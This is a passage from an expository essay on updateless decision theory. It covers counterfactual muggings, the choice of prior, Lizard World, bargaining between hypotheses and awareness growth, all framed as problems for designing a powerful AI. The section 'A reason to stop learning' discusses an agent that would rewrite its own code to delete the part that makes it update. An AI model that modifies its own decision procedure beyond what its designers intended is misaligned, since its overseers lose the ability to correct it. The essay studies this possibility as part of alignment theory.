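|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

An AI that treats its response to the other result as fixed always gains $100 by refusing, so it refuses and ends up in the bottom row instead of the top one.

Chris Leong later posed a sharper version of the problem in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Before telling you how a coin landed and asking for $1, Omega predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way and seals the prediction in an envelope. If the prediction is that you would have refused, Omega does $1 million of damage to you. One commenter wasn't worried, because any punishment seemed to depend on an alternative self who didn't exist. Another replied that the prediction is a fact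 about the actual world. If someone announces that they would refuse on either result, we know that the envelope contains a prediction of refusal.

That reply also suggests a way to win the money without being updateless. An AI that has seen tails can treat its choice as evidence of how it would have responded to heads. Suppose the probability that it would have paid on heads is *c* higher if it pays now than if it refuses. Paying is then worth $10,000 × *c* − $100 more than refusing, so an EDT agent should pay if *c* is above one percentage point, even if it accepts that the coin landed tails and cares only about money in the actual world.

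When someone raised this objection, Leong agreed it was a good one and suggested charging $200 on tails and $100 on heads. Paying on one side would no longer automatically mean paying on the other. The change doesn't help much, because an AI that decides to pay $200 for $10,000 will nearly always decide to pay $100 for it.

The symmetrical problem shows that an agent can go wrong by treating its responses in different branches as unrelated, but it gives no reason to accept a loss in one branch for a gain in another. Suppose Omega cuts the reward on tails to *R* dollars and changes nothing else. A payer then nets *R* − $100 on tails, so it gains on both heads and tails as long as *R* is above $100. Below that amount, paying on tails leaves it worse off in the actual world, whatever its choice implies about heads. At *R* = 0, it gives up $100 for a result that did not occur, as in the ordinary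 mugging.

### Different reasons for paying

Stastny asks what could lead somebody who isn't already updateless to act as if they were, and finds four motivations. They support different policies.

| Reason for paying | Does it apply if the AI had no earlier chance to commit? | Does it apply to a logical coin? |
|---|---|---|
| A general commitment made in advance | No | Yes, if the fact was unknown when the AI committed itself |
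| Caring about counterfactual worlds | Yes, if the AI thinks the other world likely enough to exist | Hardly, because the other world is impossible |
| Suspecting that one is a simulation | Yes | Unclear |
| Rejecting the rival theories | Yes | Depends on how one completes UDT |

Stastny finds the general commitment relatively unproblematic, but it can't justify ignoring anything the agent knew from the start. Caring about counterfactual worlds can justify ignoring even empirical facts the agent has always known, but it doesn't give an orthodox CDT agent a reason to pay, because its act has no effect on those worlds. Suspecting that it is being simulated can give a CDT agent a reason to pay, but this involves anthropic reasoning, which is about which of several possible observers one is. Some combinations of anthropic and decision theories lead an agent to accept bets that together are certain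 to lose money.

The fourth motivation is that the alternatives to UDT seem flawed. CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT seems to go wrong in XOR blackmail. If either you will pay or your house has termites, but not both, an honest predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000. EDT pays because paying is good evidence that there are no termites, even though paying does nothing to remove them. Stastny thinks the best reason for rejecting updateful theories is that they depend on anthropic reasoning. Ruling out the alternatives still doesn't settle which version of UDT to adopt or which prior to give it.

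One philosopher gives different reasons for cooperating with a copy and for paying after a lost toss. They would cooperate with an exact copy of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma because the two are bound to act alike, so sending the copy money ensures that it sends money back. This direct reason to cooperate holds as well after the copying as before, but it can't support paying after a lost toss, when nothing the AI does will bring it any money. In that case, the philosopher appeals to the policy one would have wanted to commit to, and suspects that whether to call such acts "rational" is partly a question about words.

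The same philosopher is less sure which earlier point of view the AI should choose its policy from. Nesov's AI never knew the rules of the game without also knowing that it had lost, so it may never have had the point of view from which paying is the best policy.

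## By whose probabilities should the AI's commitments be judged?

An updateless AI follows the policy that looks best by its prior, so the choice of prior largely determines what it does. This choice is easy to miss in the standard case. We learn all at once that Omega is honest, that it predicts well, and that its fair coin landed tails. Yet to apply UDT, we write down a prior that treats Omega's honesty and skill as certain but gives heads and tails a probability of one half each.

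In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), the LessWrong user MBlume asked where the probability of one half comes from. In MBlume's version, Omega looks into an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble. If the marble is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units if it predicts that you would have paid had the marble been blue. Because the stakes are equal, paying is the better policy only if red is more likely than blue. But suppose you have studied the urn for years, your probability of red has gone from 40% to 70% and back to 45%, and a prediction market you had never heard of has been tracking the colour. You should pay if the 70% estimate is the right one to use, and refuse if either of your other estimates is. One reader noted that looking into the urn after Omega has revealed the colour doesn't count, but that doesn't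 settle which earlier evidence does.

Demski returned to the problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). A realistic agent has existed for a while, has learned a fair amount about the world, and has enough evidence to be confident that it is facing a counterfactual mugging, rather than being created with the right prior and dropped straight into a decision problem. An updateful agent needs only that evidence. An updateless agent also needs a prior in which nothing else sways its choice, because it still gives weight to worlds that its evidence has ruled out. Demski thinks this is a large assumption to make about the prior.

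*Coherent Care* (2026) calls the dependence on a prior "a real cost of UDT". The paper judges a decision procedure by its average performance in problems where the agent's probabilities match the actual frequencies. UDT finds a best policy for each such problem, but the prior has to be built into the agent, so no single updateless program is best in all of them. An AI that starts out certain that Omega's coin is fair will pay even in a world where the coin lands tails 995 times in 1,000. CDT and EDT are optimal in fewer problems, but they need only the agent's current beliefs, not a separate prior.

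### The same coin every week

In the first of Demski's two examples from 2024, the agent pays Omega $100, and a week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss. Omega says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and discounts later money enough to keep the totals finite.

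An updateless agent judges each week's payment by the prior, which makes every payment as good a bet as the first, so it pays forever. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a coin result that it has known since the first week didn't happen. Demski expects many readers who would happily pay once to feel foolish by then, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

If Omega tossed a new coin every week for 100 weeks, paying would have the same expected value per toss as with a single coin, $495,000 before discounting. But the payer would end up behind only if it lost all 100 tosses, which has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. With a single coin, it has an even chance of ending up $10,000 behind or $1 million ahead.

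One reader pointed out that the repeated mugging is much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another was content to pay for the rest of their life. The agent learns nothing relevant after the first week, so it is hard to see why it should pay that week but refuse in the hundredth. Demski later agreed that the example mostly persuades people who already share his unease. It also doesn't show that anything is wrong with the prior, since the coin really was fair.

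### Lizard World

Demski's second example does involve a bad prior. Before observing anything, the AI assigns probability one half to living on Earth and one half to living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward an agent with the policy an updateful decision theory would recommend. They make an exception for their own offer, which is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging.

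Suppose the reward is $1 million, and that on Earth the AI will meet Omega once. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 if the AI is on Earth and nothing if it is in Lizard World, so its expected value is

½ × $4,950 + ½ × $0 = $2,475.

A policy of refusing is worth nothing on Earth and $1 million in Lizard World, so its expected value is $500,000. The AI therefore refuses, even after it learns that it is on Earth, because an updateless AI still counts Lizard World in its expected value. At these odds, any reward above $4,950 would make it refuse.

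Lizard World doesn't need half the prior to have this effect. If its probability is ε and the reward is *R* dollars, the AI refuses whenever

ε × *R* > (1 − ε) × $4,950.

With a reward of $1 billion, ε only has to be above about one in 200,000. Designers usually want a broad prior, because an AI can't learn that it lives in a world to which it gave zero probability. A common theoretical choice is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every world a computer program could generate, including many strange ones, and gives more to worlds with shorter programs.

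Readers objected that other decision theories have the same problem. An updateful agent might believe that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that UDT has this problem in addition to the one with the lizards. An updateful agent can at least dismiss the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth, whereas a reward after death could still be in its future.

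Another reader suggested that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel the lizards out. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case but doubted that everything would cancel. With rewards of $1 billion on each side, a difference of about five in a million between the probabilities of the two kinds of world would still outweigh Omega's offer. He now claimed that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably often be swayed more by such alternatives than by what it knows about its own situation, unless somebody designs the prior to prevent this.

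### Two conditions for learning

Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what the prior would become if the agent updated it on everything observed up to time *n*. Demski uses these to state two conditions an agent might satisfy.

*Learning-UDT* requires that for every *n* there is a time *t*ₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility by the prior Pₙ. This includes P₀, so after *t*₀ the agent acts as an ordinary updateless agent would. But its decisions must eventually be best by P₁, P₂ and so on too, which is possible only if the same decisions are eventually best by all these priors.

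*Eventual Learning* requires the agent to follow UDT at each time *t* with the prior P_f(*t*), where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without limit. The agent may wait as long as it likes before taking an observation into account, but it must eventually do so.

An AI could delay its updates by a year. In week *t*, such an AI uses the prior it would have had 52 weeks earlier, and for the first year it uses P₀. The table compares it with an AI that updates at once and one that never updates. In the last column, the AI finds out in its first week that it is on Earth, and Omega tosses a new coin for each mugging.

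| When the AI updates | A single mugging | The same coin every week | Half the prior on Lizard World |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| After a year | Pays | Pays 52 times, then refuses | Refuses for a year, then pays |
| Never | Pays | Pays for ever | Refuses |

The AI that waits a year does what Demski wants in all three cases. It still pays when it has just heard the result of a toss, but it stops following an outdated policy within a year of learning the fact that made it outdated. However, its policy is no longer the best one by P₀. In the single-coin case, it gives up an expected $4,950 for every week after the first 52. The definition also doesn't set how fast the AI must learn. If *f*(*t*) = *t*, the AI satisfies Eventual Learning by updating on everything immediately, and it never pays Omega.

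Learning-UDT keeps the advantage that paying has under P₀, but no agent can satisfy it in the single-coin case. Paying every week forever is best under P₀, while refusing every week forever is best under P₁, which includes the result of the toss, and the agent can't eventually do both. A designer who wants Learning-UDT must therefore choose a prior that excludes such cases, or at least limits how long the agent's actions in one branch can keep affecting another.

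Demski compares this limit to a common assumption in research on learning, that the world contains no traps from which an agent can't recover. The assumption isn't literally true, but without it an agent can't safely explore. He also suspects that an agent of finite size might automatically have such a limit, since it can only believe in so many connections between branches at once. He left open whether any prior is both rich enough to learn from and free of lizards.

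A reviewer of Demski's essay went further, saying that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. Like the reader who proposed a compromise to Soto, the reviewer would have the agent learn about logical facts but keep its prior about physical ones. The reviewer expected a formal version of this idea to imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

### A reason to stop learning

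Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection to his proposal, which is that an agent that will update later has a reason to rewrite itself now. In the single-coin case, the AI that waits a year still uses P₀ during the first 52 weeks. It can foresee that it will stop paying in week 53, even though each further week of payments is worth $4,950 by P₀. If it can edit its code, it will therefore want to delete the part that makes it update. If it kept that part, it would be glad in week 53 that it had.

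The critic adds that UDT departs from what looks best in the agent's actual situation only for a good reason, such as Omega's possible reward. Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore that reason once enough time has passed, even though the passage of time does not refute it.

Demski answers that a reason that comes from the prior may not be a good one. If you trust the prior, updateless choice is best in every case where updateful choice is, and in some others. But the prior's trustworthiness is only an assumption in the statement of a decision problem. He also pointed out in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would not rewrite its own code, and guessed that an agent with a broad, foolish prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance.

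Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since supplied such a proof with their tiling theorems, which hold under certain assumptions. But the theorems show only that the AI approves of its decision rule by its own prior, even if that prior is bad. Lizard World satisfies the fairness assumption, because the lizards reward the AI for its policy and not for how it computes that policy. UDT 1.1 with the lizard prior therefore has no reason to change itself, and it will keep refusing to pay Omega.

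The three authors see a similar danger for an AI that is uncertain about mathematics. Logical induction, one formal model of such uncertainty, describes a reasoner whose probabilities for mathematical claims improve the longer it computes. Its earliest probabilities can be almost anything, so if the AI keeps the commitments it would have made using them, those commitments will be close to arbitrary.

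The critic's last defence is that probabilities are subjective, so an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. The critic cites work by Ben Levinstein which shows that an agent usually expects its own beliefs to lead to better decisions than any alternative beliefs would. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives that the agent can write down in full. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, without knowing what they are. In symbols, she can satisfy

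P_Alice(*X* | P_Bob(*X*) = *y*) = *y*,

which means that if she learned that Bob gives *X* a probability of *y*, she would do the same. An AI can defer to its own later beliefs in this way.

The critic accepts this but sees no need for a new rule, because Alice can treat Bob's beliefs as one more observation and choose a policy for responding to them. She would then have to consider every set of beliefs Bob might have. If Bob's beliefs are at least as complex as hers, she may not be able to represent them within her own. This problem can arise for an AI, since its later beliefs will usually be more complex than its earlier ones.

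Research in the past two years has made progress on trust but hasn't settled how an updateless agent should learn. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, no longer assumes that self-modifications are certain to work and gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He has since made combining UDT with learning a lower priority, according to *Abram Demski*, his profile for the AI safety mentoring programme MATS. He is now studying when one updateful learner should trust another, which he considers closer to what happens in AI companies.

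### Choosing a prior for a powerful AI

The designer faces the same problem from outside. Even if she knew exactly what humans value and had a working version of UDT, she would still have to choose a prior. Demski works through three options with his critic.

A very broad prior would let the AI learn about almost any world, but the AI would then sacrifice people in this world to benefit worlds the designer doesn't believe in.

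The critic therefore recommends the designer's own prior, which gives little or no weight to lizards. It also doesn't contain too much knowledge, which matters because an AI whose prior already includes the result of the toss will never pay Omega. But nobody can write down their own prior in full. The designer can state some of her probabilities, and she may be wrong about how she would weigh evidence she has never seen.

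The remaining option is an AI that studies humans and works out their prior. Suppose the designer has narrowed the possibilities to P_A and P_B. She can't tell which better describes human beliefs, but the AI will be able to. Suppose also that the policy UDT recommends for an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic as judged by P_A. If the AI finds out that humans hold P_A but remains updateless about which prior they hold, it will continue with the catastrophic policy. The critic concludes that the AI should update on which prior humans hold, and Demski answers that this is what he already proposed.

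A reader objected that ordinary UDT can already handle this. Say that one envelope holds $100, opening another loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. An updateless AI will do the computation and open the right envelope, because its policy can specify a different act for each result. Unless this kind of learning fails, the designer doesn't need an AI that updates.

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski showed how it can fail, using uncertainty about values instead of priors. The designer knows that humans value either puppies or rainbows and gives each a probability of one half. The AI can fill a universe with puppies, worth 90 to people who value puppies, or with rainbows, worth 100 to people who value rainbows. Soon after it is switched on, the AI will see whether humans value puppies or rainbows. The table gives each policy's expected value under the prior. In the middle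 column, people care only about their own universe, and in the last, they care equally about what the AI would have done in the other one.

| Policy | People care only about their own universe | People care about both universes |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

If people care only about their own universe, an updateless AI learns their values and acts on them. If they care about both universes, it always makes rainbows, even after it has seen that they want puppies, so those people get nothing they value.

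Demski thinks such "nosy" hypotheses are hard to exclude, though they may sound contrived. For example, someone in the puppy universe might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow universe and care about the puppies in it. The designer could give all nosy hypotheses zero probability, but human values may be nosy. A prior can contain the same kind of connection. In Lizard World, for example, rewards depend on what the AI would do on Earth.

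One reader thought that always making rainbows was right in the last column. If neither group minds which universe its favourite things are in, the AI might as well make whatever is worth more. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds represent how much the designer cares about rainbows and puppies. But if they represent her guess about values she already has and can't yet state, she has a reason to want those values satisfied, whichever they are. The reader's calculation is correct given the prior, so the dispute is over whether the designer should stake everything on that prior. She probably shouldn't if she would regard a universe of rainbows as a disaster after finding out that she values puppies.

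Demski thinks designers, like the AI that studies them, are still finding out which prior they endorse. Finding out requires some standard for priors other than what a person happens to believe. He suggests calling Omega's coin fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses that settles near 50% heads and contains no other pattern the agent could exploit.

Another critic doubted that updating on which prior humans hold is any safer than updating on other questions. Omega could ask for $100 if humans turn out to hold P_A, and pay $10,000 if they hold P_B and it predicts that the AI would have paid the $100. An AI that updates would refuse to pay, so it would never get the $10,000. Demski is willing to assume that nobody will make such an offer, as long as the AI would still behave fairly sensibly if somebody did.

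### Hypotheses that bargain

Scott Garrabrant and another researcher, Diffractor, suggested to Demski that the hypotheses in a prior could bargain over the AI's policy. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. No party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than if the talks failed, however much another party would gain.

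The ordinary mugging fits this scheme badly. If tails and heads bargain over whether to pay, and the AI will refuse if they fail to agree, heads gains $10,000 from paying and tails loses $100. Heads has nothing to offer tails in return. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains $9,900, so they would agree to pay. Demski imagines that tails might accept some muggings as part of a larger bargain. In Demski's toy example, the agent starts with $500, Omega will ask for $100 five times because of the same toss, and each side would have nothing if the talks failed.

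| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best deal is to pay twice, which matches the intuition that one should pay for a while and then stop. But this result depends on assuming that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. If the agent would instead refuse to pay in that case and keep its $500, the tails side would lose from every payment, and the best deal would be never to pay.

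*Geometric UDT* replaces that assumption with a definite fallback, the policy that an updateful agent would follow. Write π₀ for this policy and Hᵢ for the hypotheses. The AI chooses the policy π that maximises

∏ᵢ [E(*u* | π, Hᵢ) − E(*u* | π₀, Hᵢ)],

where no hypothesis may end up worse off than under π₀. In the puppy example, an updateful AI makes what people value. When people care about both universes, any change that gives one hypothesis more than this takes something from the other, so the AI can't switch to making only rainbows. Demski calls the odds that would justify the bargained policy a "fair prior", as distinct from the designer's "honest prior". Here the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19, which exactly offsets the higher value of rainbows.

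The same fallback doesn't make the AI pay Omega if its prior includes Lizard World. An updateful AI already earns the lizards' full reward by refusing to pay, so a policy of paying would gain $4,950 on Earth and lose $1 million in Lizard World. The bargain protects Earth only from lizards that want the AI to do something it wouldn't do under the fallback.

Hypotheses with directly opposed values cause another problem. If one wants as many puppies as possible and another wants as few as possible, neither can gain without the other losing, so at least one term in the product is zero or negative whatever the AI does. The rule then scores the fallback the same as a policy that would help every other hypothesis and leave these two unaffected. Demski expects that an AI built by machine learning would often have such pairs. He suggests requiring agreement only from a coalition of hypotheses that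 very probably includes the true human values, but he hasn't worked out how to choose the coalition.

Whether the AI pays in the standard case also depends on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the tails hypothesis can veto the payment. If both belong to a single hypothesis, the AI averages over them and pays. *Coherent Care* proposes dividing the prior according to what the agent is unsure whether to care about. An agent that cares only about the real world, whichever that turns out to be, may then treat heads and tails as separate hypotheses, because it doesn't know which one to care about, and refuse to pay. Demski says he hasn't fully worked out this picture and isn't certain of the details.

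## What if the AI discovers a possibility its designer never considered?

A hypothesis can influence an AI's policy only if the AI's prior includes it. The designer may leave one out because she thinks it too unlikely to matter, or because she never thought of it.

An AI that gives heads a probability of one half is uncertain about the coin, but one that has never thought of a predictor that rewards refusal is unaware of that possibility and hasn't given it any probability, not even zero. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could take that possibility into account in the decision at hand without gathering evidence or reflecting further. One of their examples is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. Hardly anybody knew then that coal affects the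 climate, so this played no part in the decision, and weighing the known reasons more carefully would not have helped.

Coming to consider a new possibility is called awareness growth, and ordinary updating can't produce it. Suppose an AI is certain that it will meet either Omega or nobody. Evidence can move probability between the two, but their probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves none for a third possibility. Demski's conditions for learning don't help, since they concern evidence about hypotheses the AI already has.

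A fixed policy may have no entry for the new situation. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that at first knows only some of the states it could reach and adds each new one to its list on reaching it. Its set of actions never changes, so it can always do something, but a policy written for the original list doesn't cover the new state. The AI might also discover a rule that makes its planned action impossible.

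The policy might instead cover the situation but prescribe a disastrous action. This is the main concern of Macé, Clifton and Kollin in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They worry that an advanced AI will adopt an updateless policy before it has thought of something important, such as its bargaining partner's unfamiliar idea of fairness. Perhaps the AI will be hurrying to commit before its rivals do.

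They compare two ways of being updateless. A closed-minded agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent sets a new prior over everything it can now conceive of, and then follows the policy that, by that prior, it should have chosen at the outset. It considers only policies that fit its past actions, since it can't undo them. To set the new prior, the agent asks how probable it should have thought the new possibility before anything happened, without updating on what it has just seen.

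### Chicken with a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or "dare" (drive straight on). In the version that Macé and colleagues use, a driver called Alice (not the card player) faces a predictor that moves first. The predictor foresees how she would respond to either move and picks the one that is best for itself. Alice then sees its move and makes her own.

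| Predictor | Alice | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves | Dares | 0 |
| Dares | Swerves | −1 |
| Dares | Dares | −10 |

Alice always dares if the predictor swerves, so the fourth combination never comes up.

If Alice would swerve on seeing the predictor dare, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If she would dare regardless, the predictor swerves to avoid a crash and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore always dares. An updateful Alice would swerve on seeing the predictor dare, because she prefers −1 to the −10 from a crash, so the predictor dares.

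Now suppose Alice knows from the start that the predictor may be "crazy", which means that it dares whatever her policy is. It needn't be irrational, since it might enjoy crashes or have bound itself for reasons of its own. Let *c* be her prior probability that it is crazy. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so her expected payoff is −10 × *c*. If she would swerve on seeing a dare, both kinds of predictor dare and she gets −1. Swerving is the better policy if

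10 × *c* > 1,

which means that *c* must be above 1/10.

Below that threshold, Alice is in much the same position as an AI that has lost Omega's toss. Suppose *c* is 0.05, so her policy is always to dare, and the predictor dares. She now knows the predictor is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. Her policy still requires her to dare, which leaves her 9 worse off than if she swerved. She accepts this loss for the sake of the 1 that the policy would have gained her against a normal predictor.

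Macé and colleagues focus on a case in which Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans always to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. When the predictor dares, she realises that it may be crazy. (They set aside the possibility that she doubts her eyes instead.) A closed-minded Alice keeps to her plan and crashes, because the predictor in this game stays its course.

An open-minded Alice first has to decide what *c* should have been. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal probability, always daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues offer the even split only as an illustration. More realistically, she might think about how evolution shapes the way opponents reason. If this leads her to a *c* of 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5, so she should still dare, even when facing a daring predictor.

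### Provoking the realisation

A normal predictor can foresee Alice's change of mind. If it expects that seeing it dare will make her think of crazy predictors and then swerve, its best move is to dare. The table compares a closed-minded Alice with an open-minded one whose new prior puts *c* above 1/10.

| Alice | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if *c* is one half |
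|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's new policy then does worse against that adversary than its old one would have. They judge both policies from the agent's new state of awareness.

They define two versions of open-mindedness. The ex ante optimal version always switches to the policy that is best under the new prior. The unexploitable version does the same unless switching would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it accepted before its awareness grew. When *c* is above 1/10, Alice can't be both optimal and unexploitable, because the best policy is to swerve but only daring protects her from a normal predictor. When *c* is below 1/10, she dares under either version.

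Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version. If Alice had known about crazy predictors all along and thought them likely enough, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her in the same way. One critic objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in Chicken. This is true against a normal predictor, where revoking leaves Alice 1 worse off, but it leaves her 9 better off against a crazy one.

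Another critic raised the harder objection that agents could threaten an open-minded AI, or act crazy, because they expect it to revise its prior and give in. The reply was that such agents can gain only by making the AI aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start.

That reply depends on how the AI sets its new prior. If Alice sets *c* to 0.05 after careful thought, a normal predictor will foresee that she would keep daring, so it has no reason to provoke her. But if seeing an opponent dare frightens her into setting *c* to 0.5, provoking her works. Alice therefore needs a way of setting priors that her opponents can't influence, and Macé and colleagues take that method as given in their model.

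An open-minded AI might also want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: a closed-minded policy may take less computation, the AI may fear acquiring beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The tiling theorems don't show whether the AI would make this change, because they assume a fixed prior.

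### Would a catch-all be enough?

The designer could try reserving some of the prior for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. This can improve a plan. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.15 to kinds of predictor she can't imagine, and guesses that against them she would lose 10 by daring and 1 by swerving. Always daring is then worth −1.5 and swerving −1, so she plans to swerve even though crazy predictors haven't occurred to her yet.

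Steele and Stefánsson give a similar example about cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might favour this in every scenario she can describe and still reject it, because she gives enough weight to bad outcomes she can't describe. She can base that weight on experience, such as how often earlier technologies had unforeseen harmful side effects.

They doubt, however, that an agent can make sense of a hypothesis covering every other way the world might be. Their own catch-all covers only what the agent suspects it has left out, so an agent that suspects nothing has no catch-all. Even an agent that does suspect something can't fill the gap directly, because it doesn't know which models it is missing. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models agents that learn how causes work, points out that an agent that knew this could shift a little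 probability onto the missing models.

A catch-all also lumps together possibilities that call for different acts. Alice may have failed to imagine both crazy predictors and predictors that ram any driver who would ever swerve. She has to choose her policy using one rough guess about all of them.

Once Alice thinks of crazy predictors, she has to decide whether to keep using her catch-all guess or set a prior for them specifically. This is the same choice between being closed-minded and open-minded. A catch-all can make a bad commitment less likely, but it doesn't determine what she should do when she discovers a possibility she had missed.

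The designer could decide in advance to defer to her more aware self. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle of this kind for beliefs. Suppose you give a probability of 0.2 to some kind of weather you can't name, and you expect that on average you will find it more likely once you can name it. You should then raise your probability now. The principle applies only if greater awareness is the only change in the meantime, so it wouldn't apply if you also took a mind-altering drug. It is less clear what to do about an opponent who mentions only the possibilities that suit them.

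### What should happen to the old probabilities?

The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, and the agent gave each some probability before its awareness grew, the ratio between them should stay the same afterwards:

P(*A*) / P(*B*) = P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*),

where P is the old set of probabilities and P⁺ the new one.

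In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew imagines that you assign probabilities of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Then you learn the concept of a leftist. If you give "Jan is a leftist" a probability of one quarter, the rule reduces the others to 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16, which preserves their ratios. But the rule doesn't determine what probability to give the new possibility. It doesn't help Alice at all, because she started with only one kind of predictor and so has no ratio to preserve.

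The rule also gives wrong answers in some cases. In a counterexample by Anna Mahtani that Pettigrew endorses, you are staying with Bob, a tenant, and hear somebody singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" both have a probability of one half. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The rule requires both statements to stay as likely as "the singer is the landlord". They must therefore stay as likely as each other, which leaves no probability that the other tenant is singing.

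A new possibility can also change what your existing evidence supports. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though you had already considered both.

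Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule dictates how beliefs should change when awareness grows, and Pettigrew reaches a similar view with a different argument. He finds that Brown's argument for conditionalisation no longer constrains the agent. To calculate a plan's expected utility, the agent must know what the plan would recommend in each possible world, but the worlds in its prior don't specify how its awareness will grow.

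Nobody can plan for a particular discovery, because anyone who thinks of the possibility has already discovered it. But Pettigrew notes that an agent can be disposed to respond to something it has never considered, so a designer can give the AI a general way of rebuilding its prior. Pettigrew also observes that people tend to abandon their old probabilities when they realise they would have set them differently had they known of the new possibility at the outset. An open-minded AI would deliberately check whether it would have set its own differently.

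### A second predictor in the mugging

The same definitions apply when a designer has thought of Omega but not of No-mega, which rewards refusal with $10,000. Her AI plans to pay Omega. The coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100, and the AI realises it might have met No-mega instead. This example assumes that No-mega bases its reward on what the AI would do once it knew about both predictors.

A closed-minded AI pays, while an open-minded AI estimates the prior probability *p* it should have given to meeting No-mega instead of Omega. The open-minded AI refuses if *p* is above about a third, which is the threshold the designer would have used if she had known about No-mega. If *p* is one half, refusing has an expected value of $5,000, compared with $2,475 for paying.

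The AI knows that it has met Omega, so it can't get No-mega's reward. Like the AI that gives weight to Lizard World, it refuses to pay, and it does so for the sake of a world it isn't in. An updateful AI would also refuse, but only to keep the $100.

Omega could exploit such an AI if it wanted to keep its money. Suppose Omega can choose whether to mention No-mega when it explains the game, and mentioning it would make the AI refuse to pay. By mentioning No-mega, Omega gives up $100 on tails but saves $10,000 on heads, for an average gain of $4,950. The unexploitable version of the AI would keep paying even if its new prior made refusal the better policy, whereas the optimal version would then refuse.

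How easily Omega can do this depends on how the AI chooses *p*. If the AI divides its prior equally among the predictors it can think of, No-mega gets one half. If somebody then describes two more predictors that reward payment exactly as Omega does, No-mega's share falls to one quarter and the AI pays. The AI's choice would therefore depend on how many variants people had described to it. Pettigrew thinks spreading probability evenly over a longer list can be reasonable when you have no other information, but an AI needs a better method if its opponents can add to the list.

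Open-mindedness also helps with muggings that the designer never considered. If nobody had thought of Omega, a closed-minded AI would have no plan for Omega's request. An open-minded AI can work out what probability it should have assigned to Omega's game at the outset, and pay if paying would have been the best policy. On heads, Omega predicts how the AI would respond to hearing about the game, so Omega can reward an AI that has never thought of it.

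The same AI could meet a swindler who invents a game and claims the AI lost it. Let *h* be the prior probability the AI should have assigned to meeting an honest Omega, and *s* the probability of meeting a swindler who always asks for $100. Paying both has an expected value of $4,950 × *h* − $100 × *s*. If the AI can't tell them apart, it should pay only if a swindler is less than 49.5 times as likely as an honest Omega.

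## What happens when other agents can predict the AI's commitments?

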